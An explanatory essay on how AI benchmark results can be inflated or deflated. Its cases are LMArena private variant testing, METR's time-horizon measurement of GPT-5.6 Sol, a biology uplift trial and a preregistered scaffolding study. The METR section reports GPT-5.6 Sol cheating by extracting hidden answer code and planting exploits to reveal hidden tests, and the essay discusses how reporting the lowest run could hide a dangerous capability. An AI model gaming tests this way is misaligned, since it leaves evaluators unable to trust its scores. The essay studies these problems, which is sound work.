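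A model's output about who made it can be wrong. LMArena's own experimental systems, which pass each prompt on to another model, identified themselves as ChatGPT. The evidence for Meta's variants is also uneven. The one codenamed "kronus" named Meta or its Llama models 73 times, while seven called "unicorn-engine" did so only 18 times in total. Without those seven, 20 variants would remain. LMArena, which knows the true number, disputed several of the paper's claims but not this count.

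Singh and colleagues could not see the private scores, so it is unknown whether Meta published the highest-scoring variant or how far that variant was ahead of the others.

### Why the best of several scores is too high

Choosing the best score produces an overestimate even when every run tests the same model. Suppose each score is equally likely to be 10 points too high or 10 points too low. A single score is right on average. If a developer runs the test twice and publishes the better score, that score is too low only when both are, which happens a quarter of the time. Its average error is

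0.75 × 10 − 0.25 × 10 = +5 points.

With ten runs, the average error is almost +10, because all ten scores are too low only once in 1,024 times.

Real errors have no fixed limit, so the excess keeps growing with more runs, though ever more slowly. If the errors follow a bell curve, the best of several identical variants exceeds the true score by these amounts on average:

| Variants tested | Excess in standard errors | Points at 3,000 votes each | Points at 1,000 votes each |
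|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 4 | 6 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 10 | 17 |
| 27 | 2.00 | 13 | 22 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 14 | 25 |

Singh and colleagues estimate that luck alone adds 17.7 points with 50 identical variants at 3,000 votes, a figure that is high because they use an approximation. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* puts the figure at around 11. Both sides therefore agree that luck adds some points, but fewer than 20 with this many votes.

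### The dispute over real differences

The sides disagree more about variants that really differ. Developers usually finish training with several candidates that are good at different things. In the simulation by Singh and colleagues, testing 20 such variants raises the best score by about 50 points, although a summary box in the paper still lists a gain of about 100 points from only 10.

LMArena objected that the spread between the variants' scores was chosen arbitrarily and determined the result. The objection is sound. A gain of 50 points from 20 variants implies a standard deviation of about 27 points between their scores, while a gain of 100 points from 10 variants implies one of about 65. Neither standard deviation was measured on Meta's models.

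LMArena also argued that the bias quickly disappears as new users vote, and that any sizeable gain must come from a better model. The paper answers that new votes remove only the random error, while the advantage of choosing among different models remains.

An example shows that both are right. Suppose the true scores of 27 variants have a standard deviation of 20 points, a value the paper uses as an illustration, and each variant receives 3,000 votes. The best score will be about 42 points above the average variant's true score. Roughly 38 of those points reflect what voters really think of the chosen variant, and about 4 are luck. If the developer releases that variant, its score is nearly correct. If it releases another, as Meta did, all 42 points are misleading. The score is also a poor basis for comparing two developers if one entered its best of 27 variants and the other its only candidate.

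The researchers also tried the method on the site. In March 2025, they submitted two identical copies of Cohere's Aya-Vision-8B without telling LMArena they were the same. One scored 1052 and the other 1069, with four other models between them. Two different versions of the larger Aya-Vision-32B scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between.

LMArena replied that the researchers had left out the confidence intervals for the identical copies' scores, and that these intervals overlapped. The current version of the paper includes them, at roughly 20 points either way. The 17-point gap is therefore ordinary noise, and the experiment was meant to show that a developer can pass four competitors through noise alone if it can choose to publish the higher score. But two pairs of models are too few to estimate how much Meta could have gained from testing 27 variants.

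Private testing also gives a developer prompts to train on. When Cohere had three variants on the site instead of one, the share of prompts it collected rose from 5.9% to 19.4%. Of the prompts from December 2024, 7.3% reappeared word for word in January. In another experiment, researchers trained a small model on a mixture with 70% Arena data. On ArenaHard, a set of 500 Arena prompts with an AI judge, it won 49.9% of comparisons with a Llama model. The same model trained without Arena data won 23.5%. With Arena data, its score on a general knowledge test fell slightly. LMArena objected that a fixed test with an AI judge is not the live Arena, so the size of the gain there remains unknown.

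The two sides also disagreed about whether the private testing was secret. Singh and colleagues called it an unstated policy that favoured a few developers. LMArena answered that it had published rules for unreleased models in March 2024, and that anyone could submit as many variants as the system had room for. But it also promised that a future version of the rules would explicitly allow every developer to test several variants. So developers could have known that private tests existed without knowing that they could test 27 variants.

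### A plan for one run and a list of all runs

Meta could have deposited a careful plan for the published run that named the experimental model, set a minimum number of votes, and made the Arena score the primary outcome. If Meta had followed the plan exactly, a reader who compared it with the result would have found no deviation. The plan would still not have revealed the other private runs, even if Meta had written an equally careful plan for each of them and published only one.

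A complete list of runs, with each run entered before anyone knew its score, would have revealed the private variants, as the master schedule does for studies at a GLP laboratory. For each variant, the list would give the codename, developer, start date, number of votes and score or, if the developer withdrew it, the date and reason. Readers who saw 27 entries could compare the best score with the median variant's and judge how much of the best score might be luck.

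LMArena was well placed to keep this list because every private run took place on its own site. Singh and colleagues recommend that it publish all private scores permanently and limit each developer to, for example, three variants at a time. Publishing the scores would help more than the limit, because the highest score among three identical variants is still 0.85 standard errors too high on average. Developers might test fewer early versions if every weak score became public, and LMArena reasonably argues that early feedback helps them find their best model. Printing the number of private variants beside the published score would give readers much of what they need without revealing the weak scores.

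A developer that tests its own model for dangerous abilities has an incentive to publish the lowest score. Suppose a model has a 22% chance of solving each of 100 tasks, and a score of 20% triggers extra safeguards. If the developer runs the test ten times, the lowest score will be about 16% on average. If it reported only that run, the model would appear to be safely under the threshold, even if the test plan were flawless. Outsiders could not count the runs by asking the model "Who are you?", because all ten would have taken place on the developer's own computers.

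### What the rules require now

Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, a set of rules dated April 30, 2026, would prohibit what Meta did with Maverick. The leaderboard lists only publicly available models. A developer that wants a score shortly before release must confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release, and must publicly promise to release it within two weeks. If the models differ, Arena removes the entry until it can test the released one. Arena has also logged changes to its scoring method in a public changelog since July 2025.

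Once a test of a public model has begun, the developer cannot stop it, and Arena publishes the score. This rule doesn't cover unreleased models, so developers may still test several variants under codenames, receive the results privately, and withdraw the variants. The rules don't require anyone to publish those scores or disclose the number of variants. The companies most likely to object to such a requirement are also Arena's customers, because Arena sells evaluations to AI developers.

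Arena marks the score of a model that went through anonymous testing as "preliminary" until it has enough new votes from after the release. In 2025, it planned a similar mark only for models with more than 10 variants tested in parallel, and set the threshold at 2,000 new votes. The current rule covers more models, but it no longer gives a number and doesn't specify whether the earlier votes still count. If they do, adding 2,000 new votes to 3,000 old ones would leave three-fifths of the excess due to luck in the score.

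## METR and GPT-5.6 Sol: one evaluation, three time horizons

Meta could choose among several scores because it had entered many variants on LMArena. An evaluator can also get several scores from a single set of runs by counting the runs differently. In June 2026, METR did this openly with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which it tested before release, and got time horizons of about 11 hours, 71 hours and more than 270 hours.

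### How METR calculates a time horizon

METR has a suite of self-contained tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with success criteria that a computer can check. To find out how long a task takes, it pays skilled professionals to complete it as quickly as they can and calculates the geometric mean of the successful times. If it has no such times, it usually relies on an expert's estimate. The shortest task takes about one second and the longest takes between 20 and 30 hours.

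METR's results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, describes how METR tests a new model. Testers use a small set of development tasks to choose a scaffold and fix technical problems. They then run the model six times on each task in a larger, separate set, for about 1,000 runs in total. This separation keeps testers from choosing a scaffold because it scores highly on the tasks used to measure the model.

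METR then fits a curve to the successes and failures. In *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*, METR (2026) gives the formula, which is easiest to read as odds:

odds of success = (h / t)^β

Here t is the time a human needs for the task, and h is the 50% time horizon. When t equals h, the odds are 1 to 1, so the model should succeed half the time. The slope, β, determines how fast the odds fall as tasks get longer. METR's software fits h and β to the model's results.

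A 12-hour horizon describes the difficulty of the tasks, not how long the model can work alone. Models usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people.

### Three ways to count a cheating run

METR's method assumes that a model that passes a task has done the work, but GPT-5.6 Sol often passed by cheating, which METR (2026) defines as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task disallows. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. In another, it put exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests. METR detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had run on the same scaffold.

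| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

METR does not consider any of these numbers a robust measurement. The upper limit of 11,400 hours is more than five years of full-time work. The interval for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which METR evaluated in November 2025, ran from 75 to 350 minutes.

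The scoring rule also changes how the model ranks. With a time horizon of 11.3 hours, GPT-5.6 Sol is roughly on par with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*. With a horizon of 270 hours, or nearly seven working weeks, it would be far ahead of both.

### How five tasks can add 240 hours

METR's summary does not give the number of cheating runs, but a made-up example shows how a few of them can move the estimate this far. Suppose a model solves 80% of one-hour tasks, or odds of 4 to 1. The suite has 30 tasks that take a person 16 hours each, about as many long tasks as METR had in January 2026. The model solves 15 of them honestly, fails 10 and cheats on 5.

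If the 5 cheats count as failures, the model solved 15 of 30. The odds of success at 16 hours are then 1 to 1, so the time horizon is 16 hours.

If the testers discard the cheating attempts, the model has solved 15 of 25, so the odds of success are 1.5 to 1. The curve is still above even odds at 16 hours, so the testers have to extend it beyond the longest task to find that it reaches even odds at about 50 hours.

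If the cheats count as successes, the model has solved 20 of 30, and the odds are 2 to 1. They have halved, from 4 to 2, while the tasks became 16 times longer. The formula assumes that the odds will halve again over the next 16-fold increase, so the time horizon is

16 × 16 = 256 hours.

Five tasks have added 240 hours to the estimated time horizon, although the model never attempted a task longer than 16 hours. The extra successes raise the success curve at the long end and flatten it, so it falls to 50% at a much longer task length. The 270-hour horizon is at least nine times the length of any task in METR's real suite.

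Discarding runs also left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that are most informative about a strong model. METR calculates its intervals by repeatedly redrawing the tasks and attempts at random and refitting the curve. With few long tasks left, some of these curves hardly fall, and the upper limit rises into the thousands of hours. A model may also cheat mostly on tasks it cannot solve, in which case discarding those runs would remove failures and make the model look better than it is.

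The choice of curve can matter as much as the treatment of cheating. METR tried about ten alternatives in March, and a curve with the same slope for every model best predicted results on tasks it had not been fitted to. If the example had kept the slope from the strictest rule, counting the cheats as successes would have raised the horizon to between 16 and 64 hours instead of 256.

When METR altered the data so that Claude Opus 4.6 passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, the model's time horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though it now passed more tasks. The model had originally failed a few very easy tasks, which flattened the whole curve fitted to its success rate across task lengths. Without those failures, the curve was steeper and fell to a 50% chance of success at a shorter task length. Leaving out the tasks that METR had made public, another reasonable choice, cut the horizon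 to 7 hours 11 minutes. Most of that drop came from a handful of long machine-learning tasks that Opus 4.6 did well on. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on those tasks.

### Was there a rule before the runs?

METR says its "standard methodology" is to count cheating as failure, and it seems to have applied the same rule to at least one earlier model, GPT-5.4, which it added to its results in April 2026. Smith's *GPT-5.4 Scores 13hrs on METR Test Only When Gaming Evaluation Code* gives that model's time horizon as 5.7 hours under the standard rule and 13 hours if exploits counted as successes. The article is labelled as AI-generated, so the figures need some caution. If they are right, METR had the rule, and knew that it could more than halve an estimate, at least two months before it published the result for GPT-5.6 Sol.

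METR's summary does not cite a dated text for its customary rule, which makes the rule weaker evidence. The results page describes the procedure in general terms. After the runs are finished, language models and keyword searches flag suspicious ones, staff also look for them by hand, and several people review the flagged runs and settle any rescoring. The reviewers therefore use judgment on the runs that can move the estimate from 11 hours to 270, and undetected cheating still counts as success.

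A written plan could have left less room for that judgment. It would define cheating with examples of borderline cases, name the detection methods, and require reviewers to decide without knowing how each decision affects the estimate. It would also fix the prompts, since METR believes that the wording of prompts and tasks can influence how often a model cheats. Preregistered benchmark studies already normally fix the scoring rule before the data exist.

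The standard rule gives the lowest of the three numbers, which matters in a test for danger. In its 2024 elicitation guidelines, METR warned testers against using their discretion to lower a total. Here METR applied its usual rule and published the alternatives, so there is little reason to suspect gaming. But the standard rule counts copying a hidden answer as a failure, even though copying doesn't show whether the model could do the task. The 11.3-hour figure is therefore a reasonable headline for comparing GPT-5.6 Sol with earlier models, but a poor basis for ruling out a dangerous ability.

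METR concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol would not enable fully automated AI research and did not meet the Critical threshold for self-improvement in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. It based this on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had shared, and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities, rather than on the time-horizon estimate. Both suggested that the model was not far beyond its competitors. The reasoning is plausible, but METR did not state in its summary which benchmark scores would have led to the opposite conclusion. A plan that specified the fallback evidence and set a limit for it would have made this part of the evaluation much easier to check.

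OpenAI also had to review and approve METR's text before publication. METR says that it changed no conclusions because of this review, and that both sides informally understood the review to be about confidential information. It adds that OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions that depended on such information, and that the public should not treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

### METR's revisions as a record of changes

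METR revised its method twice in early 2026, and both revisions changed scores that it had already published.

METR replaced its task suite on January 29 (METR 2026, *Time Horizon 1.1*). It added 73 tasks, removed 15 and updated 53, which brought the total from 170 to 228. The number of tasks that take a person eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. METR removed or modified tasks mainly because the instructions were confusing, the scoring had errors or a model could easily cheat.

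The estimated time horizon of GPT-5, which OpenAI had released the previous August, rose 55%, from 138 to 214 minutes, although the model had not changed. The estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 rose 11%, while those for two versions of GPT-4 fell 35% and 57%. Because the estimates fell for older models and rose for newer ones, progress looked faster, and the estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131.

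Readers who saw only the new figures could have mistaken part of the change for progress in AI. METR guarded against that by publishing the old and new values side by side for seven of the 14 models it retested. It had also switched testing software, so it ran five models on the old tasks with both systems to separate the effect of the software from that of the new tasks. For Opus 4.5, the time horizon was 289 minutes with the old software and 270 with the new.

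As an amendment record, this is better than most of the AI examples so far. It has a date, reasons, and old and new results, and METR also publishes its data and analysis code. But it has no rule, written before the change, for choosing which tasks to include. METR acknowledges that the new suite probably has a slightly different mix of difficulty, which it calls a natural consequence of updating the tasks "without having a rigid selection criteria". Staff who already know how models do on the old tasks could tilt the trend by choosing certain new ones, even unintentionally. Nothing suggests that they did, but an outsider couldn't exclude the possibility without a selection rule set in advance.

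The other revision, on March 3, corrected a mistake. METR's software had included a penalty on steep slopes, which made every curve a little too flat. For strong models, a flatter curve reaches 50% success at a longer task length, so their time horizons were too high. Removing the penalty lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%.

In the dated list of updates on METR's results page, the entry for this correction is a single sentence without numbers. On March 20, METR supplied the old formula, the new one and a comparison for all models. A plan would not have prevented this mistake, and might have preserved it, since the penalty was part of the method METR had settled on. In a case like this, the amendment record matters more than the original plan, because it lets readers see that an old model's score fell due to a change in the mathematics.

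### A headline number and a suite that is too short

If METR had published its cheating rule before the runs, everyone would have known in advance that the headline number would count cheating as failure. Nobody could then have suspected METR of choosing 11.3 hours to please OpenAI, or OpenAI of pressing for it. But METR reported all three estimates, which already gave readers most of that protection. A prior rule would have mattered far more if METR had published only one estimate.

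The rule would not have made 11.3 hours a good measurement. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, explains that METR needs both tasks that a model can solve and harder ones that it can't to bracket the model's ability. Opus 4.6 had already solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite, and the interval for its time horizon ran from 5 to 66 hours. In its progress report for February 2026, METR described the suite as nearly saturated. On May 8, it added a notice to its results page that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

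That notice came seven weeks before the GPT-5.6 Sol result and served as a small prior rule, because it had already put the estimates of 71 and 270 hours outside the range METR trusted. METR could extend it into a stopping rule and publish no point estimate if the upper limit of the interval exceeded 16 hours, or if cheating affected more than a set share of the long tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol would have met the first condition even under the strictest scoring, where the interval reached 40 hours, so METR's headline result would have been that the suite could not measure the model.

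METR has since worked on the suite. On November 20, 2026, it published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". The update includes far longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review. In one open-ended task, models had to design new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff considered useful.

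Longer tasks should help to bracket strong models, but they are slow to time because one attempt at a 270-hour task would take a person nearly seven working weeks. In the January suite, METR had human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more and relied on estimates for the rest. In March, METR compared such estimates with actual times and found that about 80% were within a factor of four. A task listed at 16 hours could therefore easily take 4 hours or 64, and the time horizon depends on the listed length.

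## A biology uplift trial: the planned endpoint and the later analysis

METR's time horizons describe what a model can do alone, but with biological weapons, developers mostly worry about what a person could do with a model's help. An uplift trial measures this by giving some people a model, withholding it from others and comparing how far each group gets. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest public trial of this kind in a physical laboratory. The researchers registered a plan, reported the result of the planned analysis, and then added an analysis that suggests the opposite conclusion.

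### Two arms and one primary outcome

From June 26 to August 22, 2025, 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, worked alone on five tasks. The tasks together modeled how a scientist builds a virus from its genetic sequence, but used only low-risk materials. Seventy-six people were randomly assigned to the internet-only arm, where they could use search engines, YouTube and online textbooks. The other 77 could also use the leading language models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the safety classifiers that normally block dangerous requests.

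The primary outcome was success at all three core tasks, since anyone who fails one of them cannot produce a virus. Four people in the model arm (5.2%) and five in the internet-only arm (6.6%) succeeded. The planned analysis tested only for a benefit from the language models and gave a P value of 0.759. If the models made no difference, a result at least this favourable to them would occur about three times in four.

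### What the team changed before unblinding

Hong and colleagues registered a plan for the trial on AsPredicted, a website for time-stamped research plans, before the participants started. They report that it named the primary outcome and a one-sided z-test, a standard test for comparing two percentages. It also set the times when a public random-number service would supply the seeds for assigning participants to groups, so nobody could repeat the assignment to get groups they preferred. The team registered a separate statistical analysis plan after the trial began but before the analysts learned who was in which group (unblinding).

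The paper reports these changes and additions:

| Change | Timing | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Easier standard for moving on from the warm-up task | Day 2 | Few participants were passing |
| One requirement for partial credit on a core task cut to a fifth | Before the first sample | The supplied kit had limited capacity |
| Pass threshold for another core task cut to a fifth | After the trial, before unblinding | Participants had received too little material |
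| Fisher's exact test instead of the z-test | Before unblinding | Too few successes for a z-test |
| GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 added to the model arm | Days 28 and 35 of 39 | New releases from OpenAI and Anthropic |
| Pooled Bayesian analysis | Post hoc | Planned analyses had little statistical power |

The team chose the lower pass threshold after the trial had ended, and it affects the primary outcome, so it looks the most suspicious. But the people who assessed the samples and analysed the data did not know which arm a sample came from, so they could not have picked a threshold to favour either arm. Two coordinators who collected the samples did know, but they took no part in the design, the assessment or the analysis.

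The new threshold could still have changed the number of people who passed, and with nine finishers in total, a difference of one or two matters. Hong and colleagues give the results only under the new threshold. They could have added the count under the old one in a single line, as Claesen and colleagues advise psychologists to do. Changing the statistical test was harmless because the z-test would have given a P value of about 0.64.

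The new language models may not count as a departure from the plan, since the team had defined the intervention as whole families of models. But they make the result harder to attribute to any one model, because participants had GPT-5 for only the last 12 sessions. Four people in the internet-only arm also admitted to breaking the rules by using AI tools, which a GLP laboratory would record as deviations. Excluding these four people did not change any of the conclusions.

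### The later estimate

Nine finishers provide little information, so Hong and colleagues analysed all five tasks together to make use of the many more successes at easier tasks. In cell culture, for example, about 95 people succeeded, 69% of the model arm and 55% of the internet-only arm. The pooled analysis allows for differences in skill between participants and in difficulty between tasks. It also assumes that AI help has similar effects on different tasks, so a clear result on one task pulls the uncertain estimates for the others towards it.

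According to this analysis, people with language models were an estimated 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task. If the analysis's assumptions hold, there is a 95% probability that the true ratio lies between 0.74 and 2.62 (the 95% credible interval) and an 85.5% probability that it is above 1, meaning that the models helped.

The same analysis gave a ratio of 1.32 (interval 0.69 to 2.35) for the whole core sequence, while the raw count of finishers gives 0.79 (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62). Data from the other tasks, including the warm-up, raised the estimate, turning an apparent fall of 21% into an estimated rise of 32%. Using those data improves the estimate only if help with one task is a good guide to help with another. Molecular cloning gives some reason to doubt this, because the language models often produced wrong answers there and slightly fewer people succeeded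 with them (16%) than without (18%).

Multiplying the typical-task figure across the three core tasks would also be a mistake. It would give 1.42³, or almost a threefold uplift, which is more than twice the analysis's own estimate for the sequence.

The team compared four versions of the analysis and chose the one that best predicted data it had not been fitted to. The second-best version predicted almost as well, and all four gave broadly similar pooled estimates, so the result does not seem to depend on this choice. If the team had registered the four versions beforehand, readers would also know that it had not tried and discarded others.

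The planned analyses left some room for choice. The cell culture result was not significant among all 153 participants (P = 0.059), but it was among the 128 who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions (P = 0.025). The team had planned both analyses but did not correct for testing four tasks, which raises the risk of at least one false positive from 5% to 18.5% if the tests are independent. Hong and colleagues write in their discussion that access to language models improved cell culture, which is a stronger claim than their main analysis supports.

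### If only one analysis had appeared

In their planned analysis, Hong and colleagues found that slightly fewer people finished the whole sequence with language models than without. Their pooled analysis found that the models probably raised the chance of success at a typical task by about 40%. Readers who saw only the planned analysis might have concluded that the models were of no use to a novice with bad intentions, while readers who saw only the pooled analysis would naturally have assumed that more people in the model arm finished the whole sequence.

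The paper contains both analyses and labels the pooled one post hoc, so readers can weigh them. Summaries of the trial have been less careful. Active Site, the non-profit that ran the trial, published a plain-language account, *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, which gives the two completion rates and then a range of 0.69 to 2.4 as "our best estimate" of the uplift. That range comes from the pooled analysis, but the account does not mention that the team added that analysis afterwards. *From Protocol to Pipette* (2026), a commentary from the University of Virginia, describes the 1.4-fold figure as an improvement in "step-by-step advancement". The figure measures success at a typical task, and the team analysed progress through the steps separately.

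In that other analysis, the model arm was ahead at 21 of 22 steps, or at 16 of 17 in Active Site's account. Either count is weaker evidence than it appears, because the steps are not independent tests. Only people who complete the early steps of a task can reach the later ones, so an early lead tends to persist at later steps.

The unplanned analysis in this trial makes the technology look more dangerous, whereas a switched primary outcome in a drug trial can make a failed treatment look successful. The trial's funders included the Frontier Model Forum, whose member companies had little to gain from such a result, and Hong and colleagues report that the funders had no authority over the design. A rule that disregarded every unplanned analysis would therefore have left this warning out of the safety record. It is better to treat such a warning as a reason to run a new trial than as proof of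 uplift.

### What the null result rules out

A confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62 means that the data are compatible with language models cutting a novice's chance of finishing to about a quarter or multiplying it by 2.6. The interval includes 1, which means no effect, but it also includes substantial uplift. The trial would be evidence of safety only if the whole interval lay below a level of uplift that someone had declared tolerable in advance. Hong and colleagues note that there is no consensus on what level of uplift is meaningful, and they designed the trial to detect an effect rather than to show that it was below a limit.

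Without such a limit, a developer might count "no significant difference" as a pass, which would make smaller trials easier to pass. In the internet-only arm, 5 of 76 people finished. The planned test would have shown a significant difference only if at least 13 of the 77 people in the model arm had finished, about 2.6 times the rate. In a trial with 20 people per arm and one finisher without the model, the difference would be significant only with at least six finishers in the model arm. A developer that ran the smaller trial could see a fivefold difference and still report no significant difference.

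The trial does rule out the large effect that many experts expected, at least in percentage points. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 biosecurity experts, virologists and superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions) for forecasts before the results were known. The median forecasts were 12% without language models and 27% with them, a gain of 15 percentage points. The confidence interval for the actual difference runs from a loss of 9.9 points to a gain of 6.9, so a gain of 15 is well outside it.

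As a ratio, however, the same forecast is 27 / 12 = 2.25, which lies inside the interval of 0.24 to 2.62. Both comparisons are correct, and they differ because so few people finished that even doubling the rate would have added only a few percentage points. A limit in percentage points and a limit as a ratio could therefore lead to opposite verdicts on the same trial, so the plan would have to specify which one counts.

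### A rare outcome and old models

The team had expected far more participants to finish. It assumed that 18.8% of the internet-only arm and 40.4% of the model arm would do so, which gave a trial of 150 participants a 90% chance of producing a significant result. Its assumptions for the internet-only arm were close for cell culture (53% expected, 55% actual) but much too high for molecular cloning (58.5% expected, 18% actual) and virus production (42% expected, 12% actual). With so few finishers, the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, from a success rate of about 6.6% to 12%.

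Hong and colleagues could have dealt with part of this problem before unblinding. They replaced the z-test because there were so few successes, so they must have known about the shortage when they wrote the analysis plan. If they had included the pooled analysis in that plan, it would have been a pre-specified response to a rare outcome. The original registration could even have included a rule, such as switching to a measure of partial progress if fewer than 10% of all participants finished. Staff can calculate that percentage without knowing who was in which arm.

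Some conventions from clinical trials also make a danger test less sensitive. The main analysis included 25 people who left early or missed too many sessions, and counted them as failures if they had not finished. In a drug trial, keeping everyone in the analysis prevents a company from dropping patients who did badly. Here, two people assigned to the model arm left within 48 hours without ever using a language model, and their failures still counted towards that arm's result. Including everyone had little effect on the primary outcome, since the ratio among regular attenders was 0.80, but it could hide a real uplift in a trial with higher dropout.

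The plan also left elicitation effort to the participants. They received four hours of general training, and then some used the language models heavily and others hardly at all. Forty per cent of the model arm never uploaded an image, although a photograph of a failed experiment might have helped a model find the mistake. People who used the models more did not succeed more often at cell culture, so more use alone might not have helped. Still, a determined attacker could spend months learning to get better answers, or use software someone else had built for that purpose.

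When the paper appeared in February 2026, the language models in the trial were at least six months old. In a post for METR (2026), Luca Righetti, a senior author of the trial, writes that four frontier models came out while it was running. The trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year, while developers often have only days or weeks between finishing a model and planning its release. Righetti proposes running trials about every six months and using benchmarks to test each model in between. He limits the proposal to releases that a developer can at least partly reverse, for instance by tightening safeguards if the next trial finds an uplift. This excludes models whose weights anyone can download, because a developer cannot recall them.

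### Later trials

The trial does not yet seem to have a published follow-up using 2026 models. Later in February 2026, Zhang and colleagues at Scale AI and SecureBio published a study of novices answering biology questions on a computer. The commentary *From Protocol to Pipette* reports that novices with language models were about four times as accurate as those without, and beat experts on three of the four question sets that had expert scores. It describes the laboratory trial as preregistered but does not mention a registration for Zhang's study. The two results are compatible, because answering questions on a computer does not require the steady hands or sterile technique that laboratory work does.

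Parry and colleagues also asked their forecasters about repeats of the laboratory trial. After learning the 2025 results, the forecasters gave median forecasts of 7% for the model arm in 2026 and 11% in 2030. Even if the 2030 forecast is right, a trial of the same size with the same primary outcome would probably not detect the improvement unless the internet-only arm did much worse than in 2025.

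The forecasters also considered a larger uplift, in which 25% finished with language models and 5% without. In that case, their median estimate of the chance of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028 would rise from 0.3% to 0.7%. These are judgments, but the forecasters made them before anyone knew the result of a repeat. Righetti wants AI companies to likewise consider beforehand which trial results would require them to strengthen their safeguards.

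## Preregistered tests of language models

Researchers registered the biology trial's plan before any participant had started work, so nobody could have known the results while writing it. That is harder to guarantee when the only participant is a language model, because anyone with access to the model can run the test privately, often within hours, and write the plan after seeing the scores. Researchers have still registered such tests, including a large one from 2026 that has a detailed record of changes.

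### A margin of two percentage points

Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, asked whether a model's safety scores still hold once a scaffold surrounds it. He gave six models the same questions in four configurations:

- Direct: the model simply answered.
- ReAct: the model could reason in steps and use simple tools such as a calculator.
- Critic: a second call to the same model criticised the answer, and the model could revise it once.
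- Map-reduce: the model split the question into parts, answered each in a separate call, and combined the answers in a last call.

The questions came from four benchmarks. BBQ covers social bias, and TruthfulQA covers common misconceptions. A third measures sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. The fourth combines XSTest and OR-Bench, which test whether a model refuses harmful requests and answers harmless ones that sound similar. Gringras collected 62,808 answers, excluded 2,696 and analysed the remaining 60,112.

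His registered plan included an equivalence margin of 2 percentage points. An ordinary significance test checks whether the data contradict the assumption that there is no difference. In an equivalence test, the researcher instead has to reject the assumption that the difference is at least as large as the margin, in both directions. With the usual 5% error rate for each direction, that means calculating a 90% confidence interval and checking that all of it lies between −2 and +2 points.

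A small study will usually fail such a test, even if it finds no difference. Suppose a developer asks a model 500 questions with a scaffold and another 500 without one, and the model answers 90% safely both times. The observed difference is zero, but the 90% confidence interval runs from about −3.1 to +3.1 points, which is too wide for a margin of 2 points.

In the scaffolding study, 75.9% of the answers to direct questions were safe. ReAct and the critic each lowered the rate by 0.8 percentage points, with 90% intervals of −1.19 to −0.30 and −1.37 to −0.28. Both differences were statistically significant and equivalent to zero under the registered margin, so they were probably real but too small to matter by the standard Gringras had set. Map-reduce lowered the rate by 7.3 points, far outside the margin.

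With a margin of 1 point, neither ReAct nor the critic would have passed. Gringras justified the 2-point margin as the smallest difference that could plausibly affect a deployment decision. Others could defend 1 or 3, but because he registered the margin in advance, readers don't have to wonder whether he chose it after seeing an interval that ended at −1.37.

The plan must also specify what the margin applies to. The critic passed the test on the average of the four benchmarks largely because a 7.6-point drop in the bias score was offset by gains elsewhere, including 4.1 points on TruthfulQA. When Gringras tested each benchmark separately, only 4 of the 12 comparisons showed equivalence. A developer that registered a margin for the average alone could truthfully report equivalence while one kind of safety got much worse.

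In a test for dangerous capabilities, only the upper limit matters, because a model being less helpful to an attacker is not a concern. The 95% interval in the biology trial reached a gain of 6.9 percentage points, so the result would have passed with a limit of 10 points and failed with a limit of 5. Choosing the limit after the trial could therefore have produced either verdict.

### The questions that did not measure sycophancy

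The most serious change to the plan concerned sycophancy. Gringras had registered 500 questions from a collection Anthropic published, but later realised that they did not test a safety property. A typical question asked whether the model used a self-attention mechanism, a standard component of language models. Answering it correctly depends on knowing about AI, not on disagreeing with a user.

In an addendum to the registration, he added 500 questions in which a user expresses a strong opinion and the model must choose whether to go along with it. He kept the old questions as a control to check whether scaffolds disturb the recall of plain facts, and published the results from those 12,000 answers separately.

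In GLP terms this was an amendment, and a good one in most respects. Anyone can verify the reason for it by reading the old questions, whatever the scores were. The old results are also public, so Gringras could not have used the switch to hide them. But he doesn't date the addendum in the paper, and he mentions that early data collection used the old questions, so readers can't tell how many results he had seen when he made the change.

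Gringras had registered a prediction that the critic would reduce sycophancy. It did so by 2.1 points on the new questions, but made no significant difference for any model on the old ones. Of his four registered predictions about individual benchmarks, this is the only one he counts as confirmed, and the confirmation rests on questions he chose after the original registration.

He also reports that the other three predictions failed. For example, he had expected no scaffold to affect TruthfulQA, but map-reduce cut the score from 83.5% to 64.2%. Without the registration, he could have claimed he had suspected that drop all along.

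### Nine entries in the log

The paper has a numbered log of nine departures from the registration, although the replacement of the sycophancy questions is not among them. In five entries, the study still differs from the plan:

| Element | Registered | Done |
|---|---|---|
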